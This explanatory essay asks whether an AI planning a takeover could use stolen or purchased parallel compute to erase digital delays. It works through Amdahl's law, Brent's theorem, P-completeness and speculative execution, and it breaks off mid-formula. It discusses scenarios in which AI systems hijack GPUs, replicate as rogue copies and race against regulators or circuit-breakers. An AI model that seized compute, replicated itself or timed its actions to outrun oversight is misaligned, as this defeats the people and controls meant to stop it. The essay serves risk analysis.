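# Whether stolen or purchased parallel compute can remove the delays in an AI's digital plans

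## What does the claim say, and which delays does it concern?

An AI takeover scenario describes how an AI system could gain control over human affairs against people's wishes. Writers on AI risk use such scenarios, some as fiction and some as forecasts, to work out which steps a takeover would need and where somebody could stop it. Some of the steps are physical, such as building a factory. Many happen entirely on computers, and these also take time. Suppose an AI's plan calls for a second, specialised model that takes 20 hours to train on the hardware the AI has. Nothing that depends on the new model can begin until the training finishes, and somebody may notice what is going on in the meantime.

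Some writers treat delays of this sort as a shortage of hardware. An AI with enough bought or stolen computers could divide the training among them and finish sooner. Where a step needs the result of the step before it, the AI could guess the likely results, start work on all of them at once and keep the branch that turned out right. In its strongest form the claim does not require instantaneous computation. It requires only that the digital steps, added together, cost so little time that the pace of the plan depends on other things. For that, four premises have to hold:

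1. An AI could buy or steal large amounts of computing power ("compute" for short), and could do so quickly.
2. Most digital work divides among machines.
3. Where the work does not divide, an AI can guess ahead by running many possible continuations at once.
4. The extra machines bring no offsetting cost, either because they are scarce or because using them makes discovery more likely.

Every important digital delay has to be removable by either dividing the work or guessing ahead. If neither method works on some common kind of delay, the conclusion fails however many machines the AI has. The AI also needs enough machines. If guessing one step ahead among ten possibilities takes ten machines, guessing two steps ahead takes a hundred. So a reader could accept a mild version of each premise and still reject the conclusion, because guessing ahead may need far more machines than anyone could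 steal unnoticed.

### Wall-clock time, work and span

Someone takes six loads of washing to a laundrette, where a combined machine needs 40 minutes to wash a load and 60 minutes to dry it. One machine takes 600 minutes to do all six loads. That is the job's *wall-clock time*, the time that passes between the start and end of a task. It is also the job's *work*, which in computing means the total computing a task needs, measured as the time one machine would take. Six machines running side by side finish the job in 100 minutes. The *speedup*, which is wall-clock time on one machine divided by wall-clock time on many, is six.

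With sixty machines the laundry still takes 100 minutes, because drying has to follow washing. Computer scientists use the term *span* for the time taken by the longest chain of steps that must happen in order. It is the shortest wall-clock time possible with unlimited machines of the same speed.

*Latency* is how long one result takes, and *throughput* is how many results arrive per unit of time. Going from one machine to six raises the laundrette's throughput from 0.6 loads an hour to 3.6, but each load still takes 100 minutes, and only a faster machine would shorten that. The claim about AI takeover concerns wall-clock time, but many of the striking numbers people cite when discussing it measure throughput.

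### Where the idea appears

The idea is older than today's language models. Sotala (2012) noted in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* that a digital mind could get more hardware by buying it or by hacking. He estimated that a network of hijacked computers as large as the criminal ones known at the time could run 12,000 copies of a single mind if personal computers were a hundred times faster than in 2012. He called this estimate relatively conservative.

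*It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), a takeover story by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, is organised by elapsed time, and its first heading is "1 Second". According to the plot summary in *What if Agent 4 breaks out*, the AI acquires money for compute, compromises a billion devices and then becomes far more powerful through highly parallel training. An attempt to lock down the internet fails. The story contains nearly the whole argument, including the assumption that a huge operation would be hard to stop once it had spread.

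The best-known recent version is the story of Sable in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Sable is a fictional AI built by a fictional company, Galvanic, whose scientists find that it performs better the more machines it runs on, which they call a parallel scaling law. According to the passages collected in *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a comparison by AI in Context, which made a film version, Sable runs for sixteen hours on 200,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. It thinks in vectors, long lists of numbers that take the place of words, and produces a hundred per second on each chip, or over a trillion in total. If each vector were worth one English word, a person would need fourteen thousand years to think them all.

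The fourteen thousand years are a measure of work. A single GPU running at a hundred vectors a second produces about 5.8 million vectors in sixteen hours, which is equivalent to thirty days of human thinking at the book's rate (200 words a minute, sixteen hours a day). So the longest chain of thought that Sable could complete overnight, with each thought building on the last, is about a month long in human terms, which is still a lot for one night but far less than fourteen thousand years.

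In the story, a parallel scaling law closes the gap, and Yudkowsky and Soares stipulate that law. It comes from a new training method, and it makes the machines behave "more like 200,000 brains sharing memories and what they learn" than like 200,000 people talking. AI in Context left the law out of the film, for simplicity and to stay closer to existing systems, and had Sable run as 200,000 separate copies instead. According to *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, it hardly matters in the later stages of the story whether one AI or a collection of them carries out the plan. That may be right about who wins, but it matters a good deal for the length of the delays, since separate copies have to read and check one another's results. The 200,000 GPUs also belong to Galvanic, which is running Sable on purpose, so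 this part of the story is not evidence about whether an AI could steal that many.

A scenario by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt does involve stolen compute. It rests on his forecast in *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (2023) about a hypothetical language model from 2030. He estimated that the organisation training such a model would have enough compute for copies of it to do 1.8 million years of work at human speed, and that at five times human speed they could finish that work in 2.4 months. In the scenario, a user asks the model to collect facts about physics and leaves it running for weeks, and gathering information becomes an overriding drive. To gather information faster, the model breaks into machines with GPUs and runs thousands of copies of itself, which can do 50 "years" of thinking in one week.

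Steinhardt's 50 years are 2,600 weeks of work, which 2,600 copies at human speed can do in one week if they can look for different things separately, though each copy still thinks for only a week. Systems engineers he consulted thought that a large model spread over hijacked consumer machines would run about a thousand times less efficiently than on specialised chips, and might take a second or more to produce each token (a word or a piece of one). They found small data centres more plausible. Steinhardt put the probability that something like any one of his scenarios is possible at between 3% and 20%, assuming that a system this capable exists.

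Forum writers often reach the same conclusion by arguing that there is a *compute overhang*, meaning that the hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when somebody first writes the software. One such calculation starts with the roughly 24,000 GPUs on which Meta trained Llama 3 70B. If each GPU can produce 2,000 tokens a second and one copy of the model needs 40, the cluster can run 1.2 million copies at once. Commenters replied that each copy also needs memory for whatever it is working on, and that memory may run out before processing power does. The spare hardware may also be gone. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* reports that before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, factories were making close to 100 million GPUs a year, mostly for video games, and could easily switch to AI chips, but that a shortage has followed.

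The strongest statement on whether an AI could get the machines comes from METR (2024), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, which found no "decisive barriers" to rogue AI agents multiplying until they could do the work of thousands or millions of people. Ånestrand (2025), in *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, built a scenario in which such copies start spreading in mid-2026. According to MindStudio's *Ilya Sutskever Warns Rogue AI Agents Could Hijack Neocloud GPUs*, Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, expects the next agents that successfully go rogue to try to take over a "neocloud", one of the newer companies that rent out GPUs, in order to run more copies of themselves. None of this concerns speed directly. METR's conclusion is about how many agents there could be, and a million agents would not necessarily finish a given task sooner than a thousand.

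### Serial speed is a different advantage

Sotala had already drawn the distinction on which the main objection rests, listing serial power and parallel power as separate advantages. A mind with more serial power thinks faster, and even a 10% lead gives it more than an extra month each year. More parallel power may not make it faster at all. He cited Amdahl's law, a formula for the speedup that a partly divisible task can reach, and concluded that several orders of magnitude more computing power might bring only a modest gain in speed. The extra machines could let a mind follow more trains of thought at once and take more into account in a decision, but this would not shorten a wait.

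Serial speed might rise as well, because many chips can work on one copy of a model so that each token arrives sooner. Steinhardt estimates that, in theory, one can replace *k*³ parallel copies with a single copy that is *k*² times faster. With *k* = 5, the hardware of 125 copies runs one copy at 25 times the speed, and total output falls to a fifth. A forum post titled *Are speed superintelligences feasible for modern ML* doubted that serial speed could rise, because processors reached three billion cycles a second in 2002 and have hardly gone beyond that since. That doubt is reasonable for a single processor, but it doesn't account for running one copy on many chips.

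His own example of the exchange seems to contain an error. He turns 1.8 million copies at five times human speed into 360,000 copies at 125 times human speed, each of which does a year's work in three days. By the formula, the number should be 14,400, which is 25 times fewer. The faster copies would still be remarkable, but getting that speed means giving up most of the original copies.

The same trade-off exists in ordinary commercial service. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, which report measurements of AI hardware, distinguish the tokens per second that one user receives from the tokens per second that each GPU produces for all users together. Processing many requests in one batch raises the total but typically makes each user wait longer for each token. One therefore cannot assume that a rogue AI would have both the highest throughput reported for a cluster and the highest speed reported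 for a single copy.

The type of machine also matters. *LLMs can be faster*, a note on Gwern's website, argues that no law of nature ties a machine's thinking to human speed, and that AI systems could become much faster than people without becoming much more intelligent. Its examples are specialised low-latency chips from makers it describes as far behind Nvidia and AMD. An AI that took whatever hardware it could find would mostly find more common chips. If speeding up a single copy requires particular wiring between chips, those machines may not have it.

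In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine an ordinary AI company and a second company, SlowCorp, with the same cumulative compute. SlowCorp has 50 times less serial time, a workforce five times smaller, and no researchers or engineers of above-median ability. Greenblatt and Lifland think it should make much less progress, and most readers will probably agree. They use the comparison to argue that very fast automated researchers would make much more progress than human ones, but it also suggests that compute is a poor substitute for time to think one thing after another. It is weak evidence for that, because it rests on intuition and SlowCorp's smaller, weaker staff explains part of the difference.

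### Five kinds of digital delay

A plan can stand still for several reasons, and they do not respond to hardware in the same way.

| Kind of delay | Example | Could more hardware help in principle? |
|---|---|---|
| Dependent computation | Each step of a training run starts from the model that the previous step produced | Down to the span, and below it only if a guess made in advance turns out right |
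| Communication | Machines exchange partial results before they can go on | Rarely; dividing the work more finely usually adds to it |
| Queue for scarce machines | A job waits until a rented cluster is free | Yes, if the extra machines are of the scarce type |
| Wait fixed by a protocol | A bank transfer clears on the next working day | No |
| Wait for another party | A supplier has to answer a message | Not with that supplier, though one can ask several at once |

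A language model does dependent computation even to produce a single token, because it passes its input through a stack of layers and each layer needs the output of the one below. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* works out how long this takes on an A100, an older Nvidia chip. A matrix multiplication that makes good use of the chip takes at least about 100 microseconds. A typical model has around 100 layers with at least two such multiplications in each, one after the other, so a token takes about 20 milliseconds and the model writes about 50 tokens a second. The chip's clock ticks 1.41 billion times a second, so clock speed is a misleading measure of how fast an AI thinks. Training runs also have a minimum time, because their steps must follow one another. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* calls this limit the "latency wall".

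Steinhardt allows for waits on other parties, which are easy to forget in scenarios that take place inside a computer. He guesses that his 2030 model could work for several human-equivalent days before somebody had to reset or steer it, which is several hours at five times human speed. He also expects it to wait for data from experiments, and he limits his largest claims to tasks that people can split up beforehand into reliable pieces or that have clear, automatic feedback. An AI acting on its own would have no supervisor to wait for, but it would have to notice its own mistakes, and checking for them would take time too.

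The 20-hour training job from the beginning may contain all five kinds of delay. In an invented breakdown, computing takes 12 hours, exchanging results between machines takes one, waiting in a queue takes four, a payment check takes two, and waiting for a supplier to approve the account takes one. Unlimited hardware would remove the queue. Even if it also reduced the computing time to zero, which the span rules out, and communication time did not grow, four hours would remain, so the speedup could not exceed five.

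### Negligible compared with what?

Whether a delay of four or 20 hours is negligible depends on how fast the AI's opponents can act. At 20 milliseconds a token, a model could write 3.6 million tokens in 20 hours, so the delay is enormous compared with the model's own step time. It is only about 4% of the time available if a regulator needs three weeks to reach a decision. The first comparison applies to an AI racing against another AI. If its only opponents were committees, the second would be more accurate, and the hardware might not be worth stealing because the plan would already be fast enough without it.

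Politico reported in *OpenAI's rogue models roamed the internet for 4 days and staged a second attack* (July 2026) that models that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face that month spent more than four days loose on the internet, according to the platform's own analysis. That was long enough to complete a 20-hour step four times. But one case does not establish how long the next intruder would have, and people can change the response time. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes automated circuit-breakers for accidental losses of control and a graduated series of human measures against an AI that actively resists. A circuit-breaker that trips within a minute would stop a plan with even a one-hour delay, while escalation through several levels of officials would allow time for much longer delays.

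Delays also add up when each step needs the result of the one before. A plan with thirty such steps of 20 hours each would take 25 days, longer than the regulator's three weeks. If every step ran ten times faster, the plan would take two and a half days, which is too fast for the regulator to stop it but not for the circuit-breaker.

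## How far can more processors shorten a computation?

Suppose a job starts with 10,000 machine-hours of work that can be split freely among machines, such as scoring a very large number of small candidate designs. The best design then goes through 20 hours of refinement, in which each step starts from the result of the previous one. On *n* machines, the whole job takes 20 + 10,000/*n* hours.

| Machines | Wall-clock time (hours) | Speedup |
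|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,020 | 1 |
| 100 | 120 | 83.5 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 334 |
| 10,000 | 21 | 477 |
| 1,000,000 | 20.01 | just under 501 |

Using 100 machines instead of one cuts the computation from nearly fourteen months to five days. Going from 100 machines to 10,000 saves another 99 hours, and going from 10,000 to a million saves 59 minutes. The speedup can never exceed a factor of 501, because the computation takes 10,020 hours on one machine and at least 20 hours on any number of machines.

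About 500 machines bring the job down to 40 hours, and 5,000 bring it down to 22. Beyond that, using ten times as many machines only cuts the time above 20 hours to a tenth, so an AI that wanted this result soon would have little use for a million machines.

### Amdahl's law

The general formula is short. Set the time on one machine to 1, and let *f* be the share of it that goes on steps that do not divide. On *n* machines those steps still take *f*, and the rest takes (1 − *f*)/*n*, so

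speedup = 1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*n*).

As *n* grows, the second term in the denominator shrinks towards zero, so the speedup approaches 1/*f*. In the example, *f* is 20/10,020, or about 0.2%, so the speedup approaches 501.

This is Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl of IBM, although Amdahl (1967) made the argument without writing an equation. He estimated that computers spent 40% of their instructions on housekeeping, or managing data. He thought a specialised machine might halve that share but was unlikely to cut it by two-thirds. Because the housekeeping also appeared to be sequential, adding processors could make a computation at most five to seven times as fast as on one processor. He concluded that effort spent on parallel processing is wasted unless sequential speed rises by nearly as much.

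Amdahl's estimate of the serial share proved too high for some programs. Denning (1988) reports in *Speeding Up Parallel Processing* that in 1986 Alan Karp of IBM offered $100 for a practical program that ran more than 200 times faster on a parallel machine than on a single processor. The offer implied a guess that at least half a percent of any practical program is serial. Within two years, a group at Sandia National Laboratories achieved speedups above 500 on three scientific problems, using 1,024 processors. By Amdahl's formula, a speedup of 500 on that machine means a serial share, *f*, of about 0.1%. The results were consistent with Amdahl's law but showed that the guess about *f* was too high. Anyone who uses the law against the takeover claim has to know *f* for the task in question, and it may be much smaller than they expect.

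### Work, span and Brent's theorem

Amdahl's formula treats a job as two parts, one that divides perfectly and one that does not divide at all. Most real jobs consist of many steps, some of which depend on others. The useful quantities for these jobs are the work *W* and the span *S*.

Two lower limits follow at once. The job cannot finish in less time than its span, and *n* machines cannot finish it in less than *W*/*n*. The second limit may look too strict, because people do sometimes report that a hundred processors ran a program more than a hundred times faster. Markov, in *Know Your Limits*, a 2013 review of a book on parallel computing, explains what is wrong with such reports. If *n* processors consistently gave more than an *n*-fold speedup, one processor could take their turns one after another and beat the original single-processor program. The comparison must have used a poor program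 to begin with. (Extra processors do bring extra fast memory, which can help by a constant factor.)

How close can a real schedule come to these limits? In 1974 Brent, in *The Parallel Evaluation of General Arithmetic Expressions*, proved that *n* machines need at most

*S* + (*W* − *S*)/*n*.

The proof starts with unlimited machines, each doing one operation per tick, which finish the job in *S* ticks. If there are only *n* machines, they can do the first tick's operations in batches of *n*, then the second tick's, and so on. A tick with *w* operations now takes *w*/*n* ticks, rounded up, and rounding up adds at most (*n* − 1)/*n*. Over all *S* ticks, the total is at most *W*/*n* + *S*(*n* − 1)/*n*, which is the same as the bound above.

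Summing 1,024 numbers by adding them in pairs, then adding the resulting sums in pairs, and so on, takes 1,023 additions in ten rounds, so *W* is 1,023 and *S* is 10. For 100 machines, the lower limit is 11 ticks and Brent's bound is just over 20. Doing each round in batches of up to 100 additions takes 18 ticks.

Brent's bound is at most twice the larger of the two lower limits. So for a given set of steps and dependencies, better scheduling can at most halve the time that this simple batching takes. For the job at the start of this section, the bound is exactly 20 + 10,000/*n* hours. Even if the refinement could overlap with the scoring, 20 hours would remain.

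Brent ignored the time that machines spend fetching data and communicating, so real machines take longer. Markov reports a physical limit that David Fisher worked out in 1998, which arises because processors take up space and signals take time to cross it. Leaving constant factors aside, a flat arrangement of processors can at best reduce the number of steps to its cube root. A task of a million steps would still take about a hundred, even if its dependencies alone would allow twenty. The limit matters only for very large numbers of processors that have to communicate with one another.

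### Gustafson's reply

The Sandia group became famous for a different set of speedups, which Gustafson (1988) reported in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*. On the same 1,024 processors, the speedups were 1,021 for a simulation of stress in a beam, 1,020 for surface waves and 1,016 for unstable fluid flow. He put the serial share of these programs at 0.4% to 0.8%. Amdahl's formula allows a speedup of only about 201 when the serial share is 0.4%.

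Gustafson's explanation was that hardly anyone buys a bigger machine to run the same problem. They use a finer grid or simulate more time steps, and they choose the size so that the run ends when they need it to. Loading the program and similar serial chores take no longer than before. He therefore held the running time constant and let the problem grow. If a run on *n* processors spends a share *g* of its time on serial steps, one processor would need *g* + (1 − *g*)*n* times as long to do the same enlarged job. The *scaled speedup* is therefore

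*n* − (*n* − 1)*g*.

With 1,024 processors and *g* at 0.4%, the formula gives a speedup of 1,020. People usually call it Gustafson's law, though Gustafson credited it to his colleague E. Barsis.

The two laws do not conflict. Shi (1996), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law*, argued that they are identical and that the dispute came from misunderstanding both, and the arithmetic supports him. Gustafson's 0.4% is the serial share of the running time on the parallel machine. If one processor did the enlarged job alone, the serial steps would take about four millionths of its time. Amdahl's formula, with that share, also gives a speedup of 1,020.

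Engineers use the term *strong scaling* for finishing the same problem sooner. HPCwire's *Compilers and More* (2015) says that some people care only about strong scaling, because their problems do not grow. An AI waiting for one particular result is in that position. If it has 10,000 machines for 120 hours and spends 100 of those hours scoring designs, it can do a million machine-hours of scoring, a hundred times as much as the original job had. The scaled speedup is over 8,300, against 477 for the original job on the same machines, but it measures a larger job, and the refinement still takes 20 hours.

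Gustafson's reply supports the takeover claim in one way. A large amount of work need not delay a plan if the work can be divided among enough available machines. A job with a million machine-hours of scoring, for example, would take 21 hours on a million machines. A wider search might also find a design good enough to make some later step unnecessary. That would save time, but a speedup figure would not measure the saving, because it comes from the quality of the result.

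### Are some problems serial by nature?

The example assumes that the 20 hours are serial. With a real task, it is hard to tell whether the steps have to follow one another or whether nobody has yet found a better method. Adding 1,024 numbers by keeping a running total takes 1,023 additions, each of which seems to need the one before. Adding the numbers in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on, gives the same sum in ten rounds of parallel additions. The span is a property of the method, and the same problem may have other methods with different spans.

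*Limits to Parallel Computation* (Greenlaw, Hoover and Ruzzo, 1995), the book that Markov reviewed, gives a more surprising case, which is sorting a list of *n* items. One method divides the list among processors, has each sort its part, and then merges the parts. A single processor does the last merge, which takes about *n* steps, so extra processors soon stop helping. Another method uses *n*² processors to compare every pair of items at the same time. Each item's place in the sorted list is given by the number of smaller items, which the processors can count in about log *n* steps. For a million items, ignoring constant factors, this cuts the time from a million steps to about twenty, but it takes a trillion processors. Better sorting methods need fewer.

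Greenlaw and colleagues use two definitions to ask precisely whether every problem has such a method. A problem is *feasible* if the time and the number of processors it needs grow no faster than some fixed power of the input size *n*. It is *highly parallel* if that many processors can solve it in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of log *n*. The class of feasible problems is called P, and the class of highly parallel problems is called NC. A problem in P but not in NC is *inherently sequential*.

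Nobody has proved that any such problem exists, but most theorists believe that many do, mainly because of a family of problems called *P-complete*. The standard example is the circuit value problem, which is to find the final output of a circuit of logic gates, given its diagram and input values. The obvious method is to work through the gates in order, and each step is trivial.

Evaluating circuits is important because any feasible program can be turned into a circuit. A program's run on a simple computer can be written as a table with one row for each tick and one column for each memory cell. What a cell holds at a given tick depends only on what that cell and its two neighbours held one tick earlier, so a handful of gates can compute it. The whole run is therefore one large circuit made of identical pieces, which many processors can write out quickly in parallel. A highly parallel way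 to evaluate circuits would give a highly parallel version of every feasible program. So would a highly parallel way to solve any other P-complete problem, such as linear programming (finding the best plan under a set of linear constraints) or maximum flow (finding how much can pass through a network of pipes).

A general method for making sequential computations run much faster on many processors would be an astonishing discovery, and researchers have looked for one for decades. Greenlaw and colleagues reported that compilers that automatically parallelise ordinary programs usually sped them up by a factor of 5 to 10, and rarely by 50. They also described families of natural approaches that provably fail, but called the evidence against a general method inconclusive. Markov found the question open in 2013, and the claim that no such method exists was still an assumption in 2025.

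An "inherently sequential" computation may delay a takeover plan less than the term suggests. The term describes how running time grows with the size of the problem, and it can apply even when more processors give a large speedup. Greenlaw and colleagues invent a design task that takes about *n*³ steps, or a month for a specification of 15,000 words. If its longest chain of dependent steps were *n* long, the task could still be P-complete, but a few hundred million processors could finish it in about a hundredth of a second. P-completeness is a reason to expect the chain to grow with the problem, but its length in hours depends on the task.

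### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) apply this theory to machine learning. They argue that progress on many important problems, including reasoning, decision making and the modelling of physical systems, requires more steps in sequence, not just more parallel computation. They illustrate the difference with Sudoku. Many blanks in an easy puzzle can be filled in independently, while each blank in a hard puzzle depends on others. More processors would therefore speed up a pile of easy puzzles but not a single hard one, even if both took the same total computing.

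They name four kinds of problem that they take to be inherently serial:

- *Cellular automata.* A row of cells changes tick by tick according to a fixed local rule. One such system, Rule 110, has only eight rules, yet it can carry out any computation, so predicting a distant row in general means working through the rows before it.
- *Many colliding bodies.* In principle one can build a computer out of billiard balls that bounce off walls and each other. A method that could always skip ahead to the final positions could therefore skip ahead in any program.
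- *Sequential decisions.* Liu and colleagues construct decision problems in which they prove, given the assumption that P contains inherently serial problems, that even an approximately optimal choice of action requires serial computation.
- *Mathematical questions.* The answer to a word problem comes from a chain of intermediate results, much like the gates of a circuit.

The last example is weaker than the others. Brent's main result was that *n* processors can evaluate any arithmetic expression with *m* numbers, however deep its brackets, in at most 4 log₂ *m* + 10(*m* − 1)/*n* steps. With 1,024 numbers and 1,000 processors that is about 50 steps, compared with 1,023 on a single processor. The method shortens the chain by rearranging the expression, which can take up to ten times as many operations. It works when the calculation uses each intermediate result once. If a calculation reuses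 its intermediate results, as a circuit may, writing it as a single expression can make it exponentially longer, and the method then no longer saves time. So a chain of arithmetic that looks serial may not be, depending on how its steps connect.

Liu and colleagues also cite measurements by Aggarwal and Welleck, in which language models did better on mathematics when they spent a given number of tokens on one long chain of reasoning than when they split them among several shorter attempts and took a majority vote. They cite another experiment, on controlling a simulated humanoid body, in which a neural network with eight layers of 256 units outperformed one with four layers of 4,096. Both results fit the hypothesis but fall short of testing it, because a majority vote is a crude way to combine parallel work and a better method might narrow the gap.

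### Trading depth for width

With enough processors, one can shorten any chain of steps by working out in advance what would happen in every case. Greenlaw and colleagues describe a method by Dymond and Tompa that reduces a computation of *T* steps to about √*T*. Processors first build, in parallel, a huge table with the outcome of the next √*T* steps from every situation the computation could be in. Each lookup in the table then advances the computation by √*T* steps, so it needs only about √*T* lookups.

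The table grows exponentially. Ignoring constant factors, the method would shorten a program of 10,000 steps to about 100, but it would need more than 2¹⁰⁰ processors, a number with 31 digits. For a more restricted type of parallel machine, the best general method known in 1995 reduced the running time only by a factor of about log *T*, and it also needed exponentially many processors. If the number of processors grew only as a power of the problem size, the known general methods reduced the running time by at most a constant factor.

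Neural networks show the same tradeoff. A network with fewer layers can sometimes do the same job as a deeper one if it is exponentially wider, but Liu and colleagues count such networks as inefficient because nobody could store or run them. They also mention a cruder method for sequential decisions, which generates whole sequences of events at random, checks them all in parallel, and keeps one that is consistent with the rules. The expected number of sequences needed grows exponentially with their length. This is guessing ahead at random, and better guesses reduce the number needed.

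If skipping each extra step of the chain requires twice as many machines, an AI that goes from a thousand machines to a million can skip only about ten more steps.

### How much hangs on the worst case

The hardness results concern a problem's worst cases. Liu and colleagues note that even if a problem is inherently serial, a parallel method may handle most instances that come up in practice, and the average case may be much easier than the worst. Greenlaw and colleagues give two examples of P-complete problems with easier special cases. Highly parallel methods exist for linear programming with at most two variables in each constraint, and for maximum flow when every pipe has a capacity of zero or one.

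An approximate answer may also be enough. An AI can run its machines on a good schedule without finding the best possible one. Liu and colleagues note that in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), one can stop calculating future rewards after a fixed number of steps and still get useful results. But Markov writes that approximation helps with P-complete problems only in rare cases. He finds it more promising for problems such as packing items into bins, where an exact answer would take exponential time. For these problems, the amount of computing is a bigger obstacle than the need to do steps in order.

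Liu and colleagues add that nobody has yet measured well how serial practical tasks are, and they propose testing real tasks with different mixes of serial and parallel computing. Until someone does, nobody can use the theory to list the steps an AI would have to wait for. Under the theory, though, some steps probably have no fast parallel method. Anyone who claims that hardware alone can remove all computing delays therefore needs to show that each important step requires only a short chain of sequential operations, or has a good approximation that does.

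### Shortening the chain itself

The 20 hours in the example is the time a particular chain of steps takes on a particular kind of machine, and both the chain and the machine can change.

If the refinement runs on one machine at a time, its delay depends more on the speed of the best machine the AI can reach than on the number of machines. An AI with 10,000 ordinary machines could finish the job in 11 hours instead of 21 by running the refinement on a machine twice as fast. Adding 990,000 ordinary machines instead would save less than one hour. To reduce such delays, Liu and colleagues call for faster sequential hardware that moves data around less. Their example is the Cerebras CS-3, which is built around a chip the size of a whole silicon wafer and can read its on-chip memory very quickly.

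A better algorithm can save more time than a faster chip, as the two ways of sorting show. Denning noted that if the work grows with the square of the problem's size, a problem twice as large needs four times as many processors to finish in the same time. He called the benefits of parallel speedup modest compared with those of a new algorithm whose work grows more slowly. A capable AI might find such algorithms, which would need no extra machines, but the search also takes time, and the AI cannot know beforehand whether a better algorithm exists.

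## Can trying many branches at once remove the waiting?

Computer designers call guessing ahead *speculative execution*. The machine predicts the result it is waiting for, runs the next step in isolation, checks the prediction when the real result arrives, and then keeps or discards the early work. A wrong guess wastes compute but does no other damage as long as the isolation holds. When a guess is right, the next step overlaps with the one before it, so the chain can finish in less than its span.

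### How processors do it

Programs contain *branches*, points where the computer does one thing if a condition holds and something else if it doesn't. Ordinary programs reach one every three to nine instructions, according to *Branch Effect Reduction Techniques* (Uht, Sindagi and Somanathan, 1997). A processor that waits at each branch can overlap only the few instructions in between, and it runs about 1.6 times as fast as one that takes every instruction in order.

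Many processors therefore predict which way a branch will go and continue along that path, treating everything they write as conditional until the prediction is confirmed. Always guessing the same way is right 40% to 60% of the time, while a predictor that keeps a record of recent branches typically reaches 93%. Small gains in accuracy matter because the average distance between wrong guesses is proportional to 1/(1 − accuracy). Going from 85% to 90% accuracy increases that distance by half.

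Riseman and Foster (1972) examined how much branches slowed programs down in *The Inhibition of Potential Parallelism by Conditional Jumps*. They took seven programs written for a conventional computer, the CDC-3600, and imagined running them on a machine with infinite memory, registers and processing units that executes each instruction as early as possible. Uht and colleagues cite this work and a later study for the estimate that programs could run 25 to 158 times faster than in sequence if branches caused no delay. A processor that didn't know the outcomes in advance would have to follow both sides of every branch to reach that speed. Each unresolved branch doubles the number of paths, so three branches give eight paths and twenty give about a million.

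*Speculative Execution and Instruction-Level Parallelism*, a research note on processor design, describes a choice between predicting a single path and following both. Uht and colleagues favour a compromise, spending the hardware on the paths most likely to be needed. In their example, a processor has room for six paths and a predictor that is right 70% of the time. Adding up each path's chance of being needed gives the average number of paths whose work is useful.

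| Strategy | Chance that each path is needed | Useful paths, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Follow only the predicted side | 70%, 49%, 34%, 24%, 17%, 12% | 2.06 |
| Follow both sides | 70%, 30%, 49%, 21%, 21%, 9% | 2.00 |
| Choose the six likeliest paths | 70%, 49%, 34%, 30%, 24%, 21% | 2.28 |

Even the best allocation wastes nearly four of the six paths. In the simulations that Uht and colleagues list, following both sides of each branch made programs run 7.6 times as fast as in sequence, and choosing the most likely paths made them run 8.5 times as fast. The speedup rose to 31.9 when the simulated processor also recognised which instructions after a branch did not depend on it, so that a wrong guess wasted less work. That recognition gave a speedup of only 2.1 on its own. The simulator assumes that every instruction takes one clock cycle, so the 31.9 overstates what a real machine would achieve,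 but the results suggest that guessing works best when combined with finding steps that never had to wait.

### Guessing one step ahead

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a search engine or a command line. It chooses an action, waits for the result and uses it to choose the next one. *Speculative Actions* (Ye, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) applies speculative execution to this loop. While a slow step is running, a faster model predicts its result, and the agent launches the step that would follow. If the real result leads to the same next step, that step is already under way; otherwise, the agent drops it and carries on as usual. The slow step can be a call to a strong language model, a request to a web service or a question to a person.

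Suppose each guess leads to the right next step with probability *p*, and the agent makes *k* independent guesses at once. The chance that at least one of them is right is

*p*(*k*) = 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*.

Over a long task, the share of the time saved is then

*p*(*k*)/(1 + *p*(*k*)) × *a*/(*a* + *b*),

where *a* is the rate at which the guesser finishes its guesses and *b* the rate at which real steps finish, both per minute, say.

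The first factor is the number of right guesses per step. In this simple version, the agent makes no new guess while it waits for a step that it launched early. A right guess therefore accounts for two steps and a wrong one for a single step, which comes to 1 + *p*(*k*) steps per round of guessing. The second factor is the share of a step that a right guess saves. It is less than one because the guess itself takes time. (Ye and colleagues assume that both times vary randomly, following an exponential distribution.)

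With *p* = 0.55 and a guesser ten times faster than the real step, the formulas give these results. The last column uses their formula for compute use and is an upper limit, because identical guesses need to run only once.

| Guesses per step | Chance that one is right | Time saved | Speedup | Extra computing, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 32% | 1.48 | 32% |
| 3 | 91% | 43% | 1.76 | 114% |
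| 10 | 99.97% | 45% | 1.83 | 455% |

Going from three guesses to ten saves two more percentage points of time and may quadruple the extra computing. More guesses cannot help much beyond that, because even perfect guesses that took no time would only let the steps run two at a time, which saves 50%.

Ye and colleagues tested the method on chess games between two GPT-5 players. While one player thought hard about its move, the other used a quick, low-effort setting of the same model to guess three likely moves and began working out a reply to each. Over five runs of 30 steps, one of the three guesses was right in 54.7% of cases, and the method cut the time taken by 19.5%. The 55% in the table therefore overstates the accuracy of a single guess. If the three guesses were independent, each would be right only about 23% of the time.

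By the formula, an instant guesser with the same hit rate would have saved about 35%. The quick setting was not instant, and a right guess saves little when the position is easy. In a test with simulated customers of an online shop, before the customer had finished asking, the agent correctly guessed 22% to 38% of the database requests it would need. When the agent looked up facts in Wikipedia, one of its three guesses matched its next request up to 46% of the time. That test was strict because it counted a differently worded search for the same thing as a miss.

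### Guessing further ahead

The agent can also keep guessing. While the step it launched early is running, the fast model can guess that step's result too, and then the next one. Ye and colleagues show that on a long task this saves a share of about

*p* × (1 − *g*/*r*),

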